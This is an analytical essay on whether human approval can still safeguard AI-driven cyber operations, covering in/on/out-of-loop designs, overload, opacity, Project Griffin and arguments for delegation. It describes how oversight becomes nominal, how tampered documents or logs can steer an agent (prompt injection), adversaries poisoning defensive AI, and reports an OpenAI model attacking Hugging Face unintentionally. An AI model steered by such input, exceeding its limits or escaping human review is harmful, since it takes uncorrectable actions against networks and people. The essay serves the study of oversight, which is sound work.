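# Can human approval still act as a safeguard in AI-driven cyber operations?

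## How decisions are made in cyber operations

Cyber operations are actions taken in or through computer networks to protect one's own systems or to spy on, disrupt or damage someone else's. Many companies, hospitals and public bodies leave their defence to a security operations centre, the team that monitors their networks, investigates alerts and responds to intrusions. Armed forces and intelligence services carry out most offensive operations other than crime. Software has long done most of the monitoring and carried out some of the responses. AI agents, which pursue a goal through a series of actions with little step-by-step direction, can now also choose what to do next. The usual assurance is that a person will approve an agent's more serious choices before it acts on them.

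That approval is one step in a longer sequence, and how much it can achieve depends heavily on the steps before it.

### A defensive decision

Suppose a company's monitoring software flags a server at two in the morning because it has started sending data to an unfamiliar address. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the steps that should follow.

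Networks produce far more suspicious events than people can read, so NIST advises organisations to use software to filter them down to a number people can analyse. The events that remain may still be harmless. An unusual data transfer, for example, could be an intruder copying customer records or a badly configured backup job. The analyst on duty therefore begins with triage, checking whether an incident has occurred, how severe it is and how quickly someone must respond. NIST regards judging the risk and setting the priority as "perhaps the most critical decision points" in the process. The factors include how much the organisation depends on the affected machine, how far the attacker has got and how easily staff could repair the damage.

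Next she reconstructs the order of events and looks for the same traces on other machines, because a superficial search can miss an intruder who is still active elsewhere while everyone believes the incident is over.

A team responding to an intrusion could propose disconnecting the server, disabling an account, or leaving the intruder alone for a while and watching. Watching yields evidence, but it also gives the intruder time to reach other systems. Small steps may not need anyone's permission. NIST suggests that organisations consider setting up their security tools to quarantine malware, or move a compromised machine to an isolated network, automatically. The authority to shut down a critical service, however, may lie with the organisation's leadership. According to NIST, response policies usually state which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, so that analysts do not have to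 work this out during an incident.

Disconnecting the server may take seconds after approval, but recovery takes much longer. Staff remove the intruder's tools and accounts, restore the server from clean backups, check that the restoration worked and monitor the server after it returns to use. According to NIST, recovery once took a day or two but now often takes weeks or months. The approver therefore has to decide early, on partial evidence, and learns only later whether the decision was right.

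### How an offensive operation differs

An offensive operation starts from an objective instead of an alert. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-12*, the American military's doctrine for cyberspace operations (a revised edition followed in 2022), describes what planners must do before anyone acts. They need intelligence to define the correct target, and they need access to it, which can take significant time to develop. They also have to confirm their legal authority for each action, coordinate with other agencies and verify that the tool fits the target. A tool may depend on a particular operating system, or even the serial number of a piece of hardware, and the risk grows when intelligence cannot confirm these details.

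Lawyers advise during both planning and execution. The Joint Chiefs distinguish a collateral effects estimate from a proportionality analysis under the law of war. The estimate helps the commander see the risk to civilians and their property and stay within policy, but an operation that passes it may still fail the proportionality analysis. Planners also ask whether the attack would expose an intelligence source and whether operators could end the effect once it has begun.

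Who may then approve the operation depends on the country and the kind of operation. In the United States, offensive operations have traditionally rested on either Title 10 of the US Code, for the military, or Title 50, for the intelligence agencies, according to *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the think tank CSIS. A 2018 presidential memorandum, NSPM-13, set up a review and approval process for military operations. *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, from the law firm Wiley, says that NSPM-13 delegated authority so that US Cyber Command could act with more agility. Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) reports that President Trump signed another memorandum on 12 August 2026, which lets vetted private companies operate against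 foreign criminal groups under federal control. The programme's executive directors must still review each proposed operation and approve it in writing, according to Paul, Weiss's *White House Establishes Program to Allow Private Sector to Engage*, and they may not approve one that is likely to cause what the memorandum terms "Critical Outcomes".

After the operation, staff compare the effects they forecast with what happened. If the aim was a power cut, this can be as easy as checking whether the lights are out. Second- and third-order effects are harder to assess, and the Joint Chiefs expect the work to need significant intelligence collection of its own.

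### The observe-orient-decide-act cycle, and where AI comes in

Military writers often compress sequences like these into the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a cycle devised by the American strategist John Boyd. Observing means gathering information, and orienting means interpreting it in light of experience, culture and prior knowledge. The person then decides and acts, and the results feed the next round of observation.

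Popular accounts of Boyd's OODA loop treat it as a race won by the side that completes the cycle faster. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) argues that this overlooks orientation, the step Boyd cared about most. Orientation shapes what people notice and which options occur to them, so moving through the cycle quickly with a poor orientation leads to quick mistakes. Critics object that the loop is too simple, overemphasizes speed and has little use beyond tactical settings such as air combat. Johnson responds that Boyd offered an analogy, not a tested theory. The analogy is still enough to identify the work that machines have taken over.

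Machines have gradually taken over work in cyber operations. In 2016 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which competing machines found and patched flaws in their own software and exploited flaws in their rivals', all without human supervision. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) traces developments since then. The 2016 machines handled only the file formats and classes of flaw that the organisers had fixed in advance, and their methods did not carry over to ordinary networks. That limit has since been loosened by advances in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error towards a goal, and in large language models, which have broad knowledge and can read and write code. By 2024 researchers had shown that an agent built on the language model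 GPT-4 could exploit 87 per cent of a set of known flaws when it had their published descriptions, though it did poorly on flaws nobody had yet described. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected attackers who were using its Claude model to break into several networks with limited human intervention. The paper adds that the newest models increasingly manage attacks across many machines without specialised software around them.

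AI now plays some part in every step of the cycle. The military law scholars Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers survey its offensive uses in the Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025).

| Step | In the case of the server | What AI now does |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Monitoring software flags the transfer | Filters and correlates events; scans systems for flaws |
| Orient | The analyst works out whether this is an intrusion and how far it has spread | Analyses code; ranks targets; combines data on how civilian and military systems depend on each other |
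| Decide | Someone chooses to disconnect the server | Generates and compares courses of action; selects containment measures |
| Act | The server goes offline | Isolates infected machines; in attacks, runs exploits and moves from one machine to the next |

The entries differ in maturity. Automatic quarantine is an ordinary feature of security products. Defensive agents that choose their own containment measures have mostly learned in simulated networks, and Dotterrer and colleagues point out that these simulations assume a complete view of the network, which real defenders never have. Pouw and Pijpers stress that decision-support tools inform commanders and do not carry out attacks. Even so, a commander who receives a ranked list of targets and three simulated options makes the decision largely on the basis of a machine's interpretation of the situation.

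### In, on and out of the loop

Suppose now that an AI agent has done the investigation and proposes to disconnect the server. The organisation can involve a person in that action in several ways.

With a human in the loop, the agent cannot disconnect the server until a person approves. It files a request with its evidence and waits. If nobody answers for forty minutes, the intruder has that much longer to act.

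With a human on the loop, the agent disconnects the server on its own while a person watches and can intervene. Disconnection takes effect almost at once, so in practice the person has to reverse it rather than prevent it. This arrangement protects best where reversal is quick and easy.

When humans are out of the loop, the agent disconnects the server and nobody is ready to intervene. Staff find out from a log the next morning, or when a user reports that they cannot get into their email.

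These labels fit single actions better than whole systems. The same agent might quarantine malware unsupervised but need a person's approval to take a server offline. Even when humans are "out of the loop", someone may have written pre-authorised limits, which are rules set in advance that say which actions a system may take without asking, against what, and for how long. The Joint Chiefs accept such rules for defending the military's own networks, where certain conditions may trigger a preplanned response and a machine may execute it if the threat is urgent enough. For operations in foreign networks, they instead ask for detailed planning, in-depth intelligence and coordination at national level.

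### What approval is for

People who insist on approval want several things from it, and each makes its own demands on the approver.

Human approval is meant to catch errors, such as an agent mistaking a backup job for data theft or picking the wrong machine. A reviewer can notice these errors if she has the evidence and enough time to read it. She may still miss them if she has started accepting whatever the agent proposes (automation bias) or ignoring warnings because so many earlier ones were false alarms (alert fatigue).

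They also want someone to judge the context, much of which the agent may never receive as data. For example, the server may be running the month's payroll that night, or the police may have asked the company to let the intruder carry on. In military operations, the context includes the risk of escalation, where an action provokes a stronger response. An attack that seems to come from one country may be another country's attempt at misdirection, and a counter-strike may hit machines in a state that does not know it is hosting the attackers. The Joint Chiefs want planners to weigh the consequences of such a mistake before responding. They also consider the risk of retaliation higher when operators cannot call back an effect once they have released it.

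They also want someone to be answerable, and the law of armed conflict already identifies such people. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan and decide upon an attack", as Pouw and Pijpers explain in the Lieber Institute piece. States disagree about which cyber operations count as attacks, so the duty does not clearly apply to all of them. Dotterrer and colleagues argue that operators of defensive agents cannot be accountable in the way existing policy expects unless they can understand why an agent acted and whether to intervene.

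Answerability is the easiest of these to provide, because a person who signs an approval is answerable for it even if they knew nothing of the context and had no way to find an error.

### Network effects and what people cannot see

Staff log in through the server in the example, and forty other services need it. Disconnecting it cuts off the intruder but also stops new logins to all forty services, including email, payroll and the customer database.

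In cyber operations, network effects are consequences of an action that spread through connected systems, including the reactions of other automated systems. For example, a backup program may detect that the login server is down and start a copy of it, including the account that the intruder stole. Security software may classify thousands of failed logins as a new attack and lock out the people trying to repair the damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn planners that effects can spread down to subordinate systems, sideways to similar ones or up to larger ones, sometimes through links the planners did not know about.

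The risk of disconnecting a machine depends on its place in the network. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) discusses the observation that cyberspace is a "scale-free" network, in which a few nodes, called hubs, have very many connections and most have only a few. Damage to most nodes barely affects the network, but damage to a hub can affect much of it. A command to disconnect a machine can therefore have trivial or drastic effects, and the reviewer cannot tell which from the command alone.

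To judge an action that an AI system proposes, a human approver needs several kinds of information, including why the system chose the action, and any of it may be hidden from her. Writers on AI call a system opaque when people cannot tell why it chose an action or what effect it predicts the action will have. An agent trained by reinforcement learning stores what it has learned as numerical weights in a neural network, and these weights are very difficult to interpret.

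The state of the network may be just as unclear, for reasons that have little to do with AI. Defenders work with partial and often delayed information, and the Joint Chiefs tell commanders that they will never have a perfect picture of cyberspace. The company's inventory may list only thirty-one of the forty services.

The consequences of a cyber operation depend on how other programs and people respond, so an agent may state clearly what it expects to happen and still be wrong. Lohn considers cyberspace too complex for any human to understand completely; specialists know their own parts in detail and the rest only in outline. He expects AI to help people make sense of it, but also to make it more complex by writing large amounts of new code.

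Resolving one of these uncertainties does not resolve the others. If the agent fully explains why it suspects the login server, the analyst still does not learn about the nine services missing from the inventory. A complete inventory would not show her why the agent chose this server over the one beside it. Even with both, she would still have to guess what the backup program will do.

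## The argument that human approval becomes nominal

Critics argue that human approval can become nominal, meaning that the person has the authority to refuse a request but lacks the time, attention or understanding to judge it. In the login server example, the agent has asked to disconnect the server, which stays connected until the analyst answers. She can refuse, as critics accept, but she may be unable to tell whether she should.

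Most of these critics write about military AI in general, and several rely on the same example, the choice of bombing targets. Their reasoning applies to cyber operations more readily than their evidence does.

### The steps of the argument

Different writers supply different parts of the argument. Joined together, the parts run as follows:

1. Approval protects against errors only if the approver can tell sound proposals from unsound ones.
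2. To tell them apart, she needs enough time, enough attention and a good enough grasp of what the action will do.
3. AI-driven operations shorten the time for each decision, divide her attention among more decisions and make the consequences harder to grasp.
4. In some operations, these losses leave her with less than she needs to judge.
5. The approval procedure works without her judgment. She can still press the button, and the log will still record her name.

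It follows that approval can survive as a procedure and fail as a safeguard.

The value of human approval as a safeguard depends on how much more often the analyst refuses mistakes than sound proposals. Suppose one in ten of an agent's proposals is a mistake. An analyst who approves everything stops no mistakes. An analyst who refuses one proposal in ten at random stops a tenth of the mistakes and a tenth of the sound proposals, and her record of refusals will make her look diligent. In both cases, her approval is no evidence that a proposal is sound. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* treats a similar condition as central to the debate on military AI. It argues that people should ask whether a system's users can exercise appropriate judgment, as well as whether the system is free of bias.

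Critics often leave out the fourth premise, but the argument needs it because AI may make review harder without making it worthless. An analyst who once had an hour for a decision and now has twenty minutes can still check it properly if the check takes ten.

The argument concludes only that human approval can become nominal, so one example is enough to establish it. An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, gave one in May 2026 that does not involve AI. Pentagon rules restrict foreign nationals' access to sensitive systems. ProPublica reported that Microsoft had engineers in China maintain government cloud systems and hired "digital escorts" in the United States to enter the changes for them. The escorts had less technical skill than the engineers and often did not understand what they were entering, but their presence met the requirement for an American in the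 loop.

However, a nominal approval does damage only when the agent's proposal is bad. Dotterrer and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI can sometimes act in the spirit of the law of armed conflict without a human in the loop, and that agents may avoid errors people make under stress. The argument shows that a person can fail to add protection, but how much protection an operation needs depends on the agent.

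### Overload and opacity

An approver can lose the ability to judge in two ways, and they call for different remedies.

Suppose the agent files 120 containment requests during an eight-hour shift, and each takes ten minutes to check properly. Checking them all would take twenty hours, so the analyst can check 48 and must approve, refuse or ignore the other 72 without a proper check. The problem is overload, because she has the evidence and knows how to use it, but the requests arrive too quickly. Adding two analysts or slowing the agent would solve it.

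If the agent files only one request all day, to disconnect the login server, the analyst can spend all eight hours on it and read every log twice. But the company's inventory still leaves out nine of the forty services that need the server, and she still cannot tell from the agent's numerical weights why it chose this machine. More time would help only if she could use it to get new information, perhaps by telephoning the people who run the services or by switching off a copy of the server in a test network.

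An organisation can tell which problem it has by imagining that a rested expert with plenty of time reviews the same file. If the expert would decide correctly, the original approver was overloaded. If the expert would also have to guess, the problem is opacity or missing information about the network.

Dotterrer and colleagues say that opacity matters more in network defence than in many other uses of AI, because a wrong action may disrupt the defender's own systems or open a gap for the attacker. Operators who do not know why an agent acted also struggle to predict what it will do next, and they lose the chance to correct it after a mistake.

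Fixing one problem can make the other worse. A fuller explanation takes the analyst longer to read, which lengthens the queue. A one-line summary shortens the queue but leaves out facts, possibly including the one that should have made the analyst refuse.

### What people do when the queue keeps growing

Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, give the most detailed account of overload in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* (2024). The title refers to an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy* in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they eat the chocolates they cannot wrap or hide them in their clothes. The supervisor returns, sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to run faster.

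Hill and Gerras expect something similar in high-intensity warfare. More sensors and more autonomous machines will produce more decisions, and more complicated ones, while the people making them lose control over when they must decide. Delays also compound, since a recommendation goes out of date while it waits for an answer. An overwhelmed officer can seek help, give up or improvise. Help will be scarce if everyone is overwhelmed, and giving up runs against military culture, so they expect officers to improvise.

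One workaround is to bundle decisions. An analyst in a security operations centre might stop reading the 120 requests and approve a single item labelled "contain the intrusion", in which the login server is one line among many. Hill and Gerras point out that she is then on the loop in practice, supervising a machine that makes the individual choices, though her organisation still describes her as in the loop.

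Another is to defer to the machine. The authors quote an intelligence officer who used Lavender, an AI system that Israel reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. The officer spent about twenty seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and said they contributed nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

People may also change the system's settings without permission. They might lower the priority of a class of decisions, extend its deadline, ask for shorter summaries or let the AI handle more cases by itself. Shorter summaries give the approver time to read everything on her screen, but they leave out information she needs. Hill and Gerras add that in a tightly connected system, each such change can disrupt the work of people who know nothing about it.

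Their essay is a forecast that combines testimony from one war with a psychological theory, that people find ways to relieve the discomfort of not doing what they believe they should. The testimony fits the theory less neatly than it first appears to. Sixty targets at twenty seconds each take twenty minutes, so the officer had time for longer reviews unless other duties filled the rest of the day. The Cipher Brief, drawing on reporting by +972 Magazine and Local Call, describes extreme pressure on lower-level operators to strike at a high pace, which is a slightly different problem from a shortage of time. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) likewise lists incentives and political resistance to accountability among the forces that hollow out human oversight of targeting. Giving people more time would therefore fix overload only if the organisation wanted them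 to use it.

People who agree that human approval becomes nominal can still disagree about the remedy. Hill and Gerras conclude that AI systems able to make lethal decisions alone are probably inevitable, and in the last essay of the series they urge the United States to prepare for such systems, partly through arms control. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), instead asks Congress to set a minimum level of human involvement by law.

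### When the machine frames the choice and reports the result

An approver who is well rested and has no backlog faces a different problem if the AI system has already selected what she will see. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes how this happens. At first the system collects data and makes recommendations, and people clearly make the decisions. As it takes on more of the work, it ranks and filters the data and arranges the options before anyone looks. The person still has the authority to decide, but she bases her decision on material the system has narrowed.

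In the login server example, the agent might give the analyst a choice of disconnecting the server, disabling the stolen account or isolating that part of the network. She compares these options carefully and picks the best. Leaving the intruder alone for a while and watching might have been wiser, but the agent did not list that option, and spending longer comparing the other three will not reveal it.

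The more original part of the essay concerns what happens after the decision. Annett and Giordano point out that people learn about the effects through the same data systems that informed the choice, so they infer outcomes rather than observing them directly. Suppose the analyst approves the disconnection, and an hour later the agent reports that the suspicious transfers have stopped. The intruder may be gone. But if the monitoring software also logs in through that server, it can no longer collect data from the other machines, and its data would show no transfers even if they were continuing.

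People learn to judge by finding out when they were wrong. An approver who hears only favourable reports will trust the system more each time, and her trust will seem justified. Annett and Giordano call the result an illusion of precision and control, under which unnoticed second- and third-order effects become more likely. They recommend continuous checks against outside conditions, but recognise that organisations will be tempted to skip them because they take up some of the time the system was bought to save.

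The essay covers military AI as a whole and argues from plausibility. Annett and Giordano call the effects on human thinking measurable but report no measurements. Even so, their point about feedback applies especially to cyber operations. A commander on land can sometimes send someone to look at a building, but network defenders see nearly everything through software, with exceptions such as an attack meant to cut the power. Annett and Giordano do not conclude that people should withdraw. A later essay in the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* series accepts more autonomy for urgent operations, with safeguards, and insists on preserving human judgment and the ability to intervene.

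### Nominal and effective control

Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) draw much the same distinction for civilian infrastructure. In *SoK*, a review from the Australian research agency CSIRO, they analysed 226 sources on advanced AI in sectors such as energy, water and healthcare. They warn that a person with nominal authority over a system may not have effective control of it during an incident. They attribute this partly to automation bias and partly to systems that act faster than people can monitor or approve. They also blame systems that pursue the wrong objective because someone specified it badly or because conditions differ from those in training.

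Their main illustration is an imagined electricity company whose staff use an AI assistant to help diagnose faults. An attacker tampers with a manual or supplier's notice that the assistant consults, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action. The operator is short of time, tired of alerts and missing some of the facts. She accepts the recommendation because it appears to follow procedure. The action strains neighbouring systems, while other tools pick up the same false information and delay the repair. The example includes both routes to failure, since time pressure keeps the operator from checking, and even an unhurried check would probably start with the altered document.

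Thapa and colleagues say control is effective only if operators have the practical authority to interpret a recommendation, override it or switch to a safe fallback. The fallback qualifies the argument's first premise, because an operator who cannot judge a proposal is still a safeguard if she can refuse it whenever she is in doubt and run the plant by hand. Network defenders rarely have such a safe default. If an analyst refuses to disconnect a compromised login server, for example, the intruder keeps access to it.

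The same gap is clearer in systems with a human on the loop. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that if the system finishes an action before the person watching could have intervened, it acted without authority in practice. The commander is still responsible for the result, despite not having made the decision.

Nobody has established how common any of this is. Thapa and colleagues present their review as an account of mechanisms. Forty of their sources concern control, but that number reflects what people have written about and doesn't show how often control has failed.

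### Redoing the work or signing it off

The Cipher Brief argues that human review loses much of its purpose unless the reviewer redoes the machine's work, which would defeat much of the purpose of using the machine. On this view, a reviewer who merely signs off is worse than no reviewer, because she adds delay without improving safety. The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions*, which addresses military uses, ranks late human overrides as the least trustworthy way to fix an algorithm's errors.

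Checking an answer often takes far less work than finding it, whereas the dilemma depends on the two taking about the same. An agent may search ten million log entries to find the three that show a stolen password in use, and the analyst can read those three in a minute. But if the agent reports finding nothing, she would have to search all ten million entries herself to confirm it. Review is therefore quick for some claims ("this account is compromised") and slow for others ("no other machine is affected"), and a containment plan usually includes both.

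The essay itself concedes that there is some middle ground in its dilemma, because a person can quickly check whether a proposal is plausible and catch errors no human would make. Dotterrer and colleagues describe tests from 2025 in which capable attack agents became absorbed in minor misconfigurations while a critical flaw lay nearby. A human tester would easily have seen which mattered more. The Cipher Brief reports that these errors are becoming rarer, though. Plausibility checks also do little against an opponent who wants the proposal to look plausible, like the attacker in the electricity example. Language models make this kind of deception easier because they read instructions and data as one stream of text, so an intruder who can write to a log may be able to steer the agent that reads it.

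Analysts could also check a random sample of actions. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a week, twenty of them mistakes, and an analyst thoroughly checks fifty chosen at random. She has nearly a two-in-three chance of finding at least one mistake, which would be enough to show that the agent needs attention. But on average she will find only one, and the other nineteen will stand. Sampling therefore suits frequent actions that are easy to undo, such as quarantining a suspicious file, better than rare and drastic ones. If one of the thousand actions would wrongly disconnect a hub, there is only a one-in-twenty chance that her sample includes it. She could decide to check every action that targets a hub, provided that the inventory identifies which machines are hubs.

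An approver can also look for evidence that did not come through the agent. She might phone the payroll manager, or try to log in from a machine that the agent does not monitor. Such checks do not repeat the agent's analysis, and they are the most direct answer to Annett and Giordano's worry about closed feedback. But they take minutes, and they work only if somebody has kept a separate source of information.

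A reviewer also does not need to verify the agent's reasoning to be useful. The analyst may accept the agent's diagnosis and still refuse approval because she knows the company is paying its staff that night. Part of her job is to consider questions the agent was not given, which the dilemma overlooks by treating her only as a second opinion on the agent's question.

The dilemma is therefore false in general, but it is close to true when operations move too fast for a telephone call, errors look plausible, actions are too serious to review only a sample of them, and the reviewer has no context that the system lacks. The Cipher Brief comes close to this position. It accepts that some human review is real. For the rest, it asks organisations either to make the review genuine, by slowing the system or narrowing its task, or to admit that the machine is deciding and hold the people who built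 and authorised it responsible.

### Which premises are matters of fact

The premise that approval protects only if the approver can judge is nearly true by definition, at least where approval is meant to catch errors and refusing is not always safe. Approval can still make someone answerable even if they cannot judge. It is also hard to deny that judging takes time, attention and some grasp of consequences, although how much of each a particular decision takes has to be measured. The digital escorts have already shown that a procedure can continue without judgment.

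The rest of the argument is empirical. It claims that AI-driven operations reduce approvers' time, attention and foresight, and any of these three claims could be false while the others are true. AI could even have the opposite effect. Software that filters out harmless events leaves analysts fewer to judge, and a good agent might present its evidence in better order than a tired colleague would. The argument also claims that the losses leave approvers without enough time, attention or foresight to judge an action, and whether that is true will probably differ between quarantining a laptop and disconnecting a login server.

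Writers on both sides have mostly argued these points from principle. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine*, a study of drone warfare in Ukraine, describes the debate on human control as "overwhelmingly normative rather than empirical". To settle the factual premises, researchers would need to compare the time a sound decision takes with the time attackers allow, count how often busy reviewers refuse good and bad proposals, and check the effects that people and agents predicted against the actual effects.

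## Two replies: delegate more to machines, or keep people deciding

People who accept that approval can become a formality have proposed two responses. One is to let machines act by themselves within limits that people set beforehand. The other is to keep people making the decisions, and to change the systems and training around them so that they can decide well. Neither side defends giving an analyst 120 requests to review in a shift.

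### The case for letting machines act

The Cipher Brief's May 2026 essay *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* poses the dilemma between redoing a machine's work and signing it off, and also makes the competitive case for delegation. AI can shorten the observe and orient steps of the OODA loop to almost nothing, but it cannot shorten the time a person takes to decide. If a team needs forty minutes to gather and interpret the evidence about the login server, and the analyst then needs fifteen to decide, software that cuts the forty minutes to one brings the total down to sixteen. Even cutting the forty minutes to one second would leave a total of just over fifteen minutes.

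The minimum time the analyst needs to decide matters little if the opponent also waits for a person. An opponent who lets software decide has no such delay, and better tools for the analyst cannot close the gap because they speed up everything except her decision. According to the essay, nobody had to choose between the two approaches until a few years ago, because no software could complete an operation without a person. Now some can, so keeping her in the loop means giving up speed.

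The Cipher Brief supports delegating more to machines only in operations where speed decides the outcome, and would keep people making the decisions in most planning, intelligence and logistics. It starts with cyber operations because attackers now exploit newly disclosed flaws very quickly, and because a mistake there usually damages a network rather than killing someone.

David Geer, a technology journalist, makes a similar case for cyber defence in *The Intent Architect* (2026), a prize essay published by AFCEA, an American association for military communications. In his scenario, an attacker finds a flaw in a cloud service and starts moving through the network within seconds. The analyst takes twenty minutes to triage the alert, and by then the data has gone. Geer proposes that the commander give an AI agent a standing order beforehand to keep core services running 99.9 per cent of the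 time and immediately isolate any machine that shows unauthorised movement. The agent acts on the order, and the commander reviews its actions afterwards.

Geer also argues that if software handled the 90 per cent of attacks that follow known patterns, people could concentrate on the rest. Geer's argument from cost is that attackers can generate thousands of variants for pennies, while every defensive decision that needs a person uses expensive labour.

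His figures are illustrative, and the two halves of his standing order can conflict. A 99.9 per cent uptime target allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a thirty-day month. If the machine showing unauthorised movement is the login server, isolating it for an hour would miss that target, but leaving it connected would violate the other half of the order. The commander would have to say in advance which half takes priority, and to do that well she would need to know which services depend on which machines.

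Officials who run networks have been more cautious. Brian Hermann heads cyber acquisition at the Defense Information Systems Agency, which operates much of the Pentagon's network infrastructure. In June 2026 he said he had always favoured automating 75 to 80 per cent of a defensive operator's daily work, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. He also wants AI to make some defensive decisions in real time, because he thinks fixed automation that waits for a person will not keep up with opponents who use AI.

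Hermann would delegate in stages. At first the AI would propose response rules and people would approve them. As operators grew comfortable with the proposals, some rules would take effect immediately. He expects the rules to be imperfect. He also said the Pentagon was not yet ready for independent AI decisions at scale, because it had no settled way to accredit them or to be sure that an adversary had not hijacked the system. He does not expect to need fewer staff.

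### The Army's wargame and Project Griffin

The US Army has begun to act on this case. On 27 April 2026 it brought together executives from fourteen technology companies for a wargame. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes the scenario, a crisis in the Indo-Pacific that has become a cyber war in 2027. An adversary's AI repeatedly attacks Army networks and adapts to each defence, arguably faster than human defenders can follow. Each executive suggested a response, and officers and officials asked questions.

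The exercise could not show that defenders who wait for human approval would lose, because its designers assumed the adversary's speed and nobody played the attacks out move by move. The companies included CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Darktrace, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). These firms sell automated defences.

Brandon Pugh, principal cyber adviser to the Army Secretary, asked whether the degree of human involvement should vary with the situation, so that the Army might accept more risk from its AI agents in war than in peacetime. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, told his staff to work out what such a "risk acceptance continuum" would look like. One drawback is that agents would get the most freedom when an enemy was trying hardest to fool them, based on their record in quieter times.

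AFCEA reported that the wargame led to a rapid development programme called ARDS. Pugh's office identified about twenty possible capabilities and narrowed them to three projects, including Project Griffin. The Army already uses AI to detect intrusions, and Griffin is meant to respond to them. It would take in data from the Army's sensors and order defensive actions through existing security tools. ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot* says the aim is to reduce the vulnerabilities that arise when defence depends on people reviewing data and acting by hand.

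The Army asked for proposals in August 2026 and received 108. In late October it announced that it had chosen Amazon Web Services, which had also taken part in the wargame, and World Wide Technology. Harper (2026), in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*, puts the combined value at $2.6 million, which is small for a military contract and consistent with a pilot.

Griffin does not yet commit the Army to removing the human approver. Pugh has described agents that respond "in conjunction with a human operator, or perhaps in the future, even autonomously", and acknowledges open legal and policy questions. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) reports that the solicitation also asks for an audit trail, adjustable confidence thresholds, a kill switch and an undo function. The Army could therefore buy one system and set it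 to require approval often, rarely or never.

### Errors at the same speed

The main objection to delegation is that removing a delay also speeds up mistakes. If the agent mistakes a healthy machine for a compromised one, an analyst has fifteen minutes and might catch the error. Without her, the agent takes the machine offline at once, and if it has learned a wrong pattern, it will do the same to every machine that matches that pattern.

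The Vanguard USA reports Pugh as saying that the Army's monitoring platform, Panoptic Junction, detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90 per cent. If that is the share of attacks it catches, the figure doesn't account for false alarms, which matter more once software acts on what it detects. Suppose a network produces a million events, a hundred of them malicious, and the detector catches ninety. If it also wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand, it adds about 1,000 false alarms, and about eleven in twelve automatic responses will hit something harmless. A human reviewer could discard most of these false alarms, but going through them would take a long time. Griffin's solicitation asks vendors to separate real threats from false positives, and whether people can safely stop approving responses depends a great deal on how well vendors do this.

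Opponents will also try to cause errors. Hermann worries that an adversary could poison the AI and corrupt its responses. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, fears that vulnerable agents would give attackers another way in. He called it a "reality check" when an OpenAI model attacked the machine-learning company Hugging Face, and pointed out that nobody had intended it. An opponent who learned what makes an agent isolate a machine could also imitate those signs on the login server, causing the agent to isolate it and create the outage without the opponent having to break into the agent.

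Johnson, whose 2022 article on the OODA loop stressed orientation over speed, explains the wider danger with a theory from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who called a system tightly coupled when a change in one part quickly forces changes in others. A university is loosely coupled, so there is time to recover from a mistake in one department. When a system is both tightly coupled and complex, failures spread in ways nobody foresaw, before anybody can step in. An approval step gives people more time to respond, even if the approver contributes no insight.

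Supporters of delegation respond by proposing limits on it. The Cipher Brief would treat a reversible action with contained effects differently from an irreversible one, and it rejects full autonomy without adequate trust because the errors could be catastrophic. It also concedes that nobody has the evidence to justify trusting most of the autonomous systems in use or under consideration. Reversibility is also less protective than it seems, because undoing an action may not undo its consequences. Reconnecting the login server, for example, would not pay the staff whose wages were due that night.

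### The case for keeping people deciding

Johnson, by contrast, thinks the spread of AI makes human judgment more important at every level of command, because machines cannot decide what their predictions mean for a commander's purpose, the law or the risk of a wider conflict.

If an intruder breaks into a military network, the data may show which tools he used and where he sent the files, but not whether his government wants to spy or is preparing an attack, or how it would interpret a counter-strike. Past cases are a weak guide because adversaries rarely keep to the same rules and often try to change them. According to Johnson, machine learning fills gaps by generalising from earlier data, whereas people can look for the best explanation of a situation they have never met. He grants that human intuition is often biased, but claims that experience, culture and emotion give people "a sporting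 chance" of sound political and ethical judgment amid confusion.

Supporters of delegation usually propose automating low-level decisions and leaving the important ones to people. Johnson doubts that anyone can separate the two, because tactical decisions have strategic effects. For example, when an agent disables an attacker's relay in a neutral country, its small technical decision has diplomatic consequences. Johnson's objection is strongest for operations in foreign networks and much weaker when an agent quarantines a laptop on the Army's own network, where the Army plans to start.

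Johnson's argument also applies to Geer's plan to command agents by intent. Armies already command people this way. In mission command, a senior officer states the purpose and subordinates choose how to achieve it. Johnson argues that this works because they share an outlook, trust each other and communicate a good deal implicitly. A subordinate given Geer's standing order would probably realise that the commander did not want the whole company locked out to save one server. An agent may take the order literally unless somebody has thought of that case and written it down.

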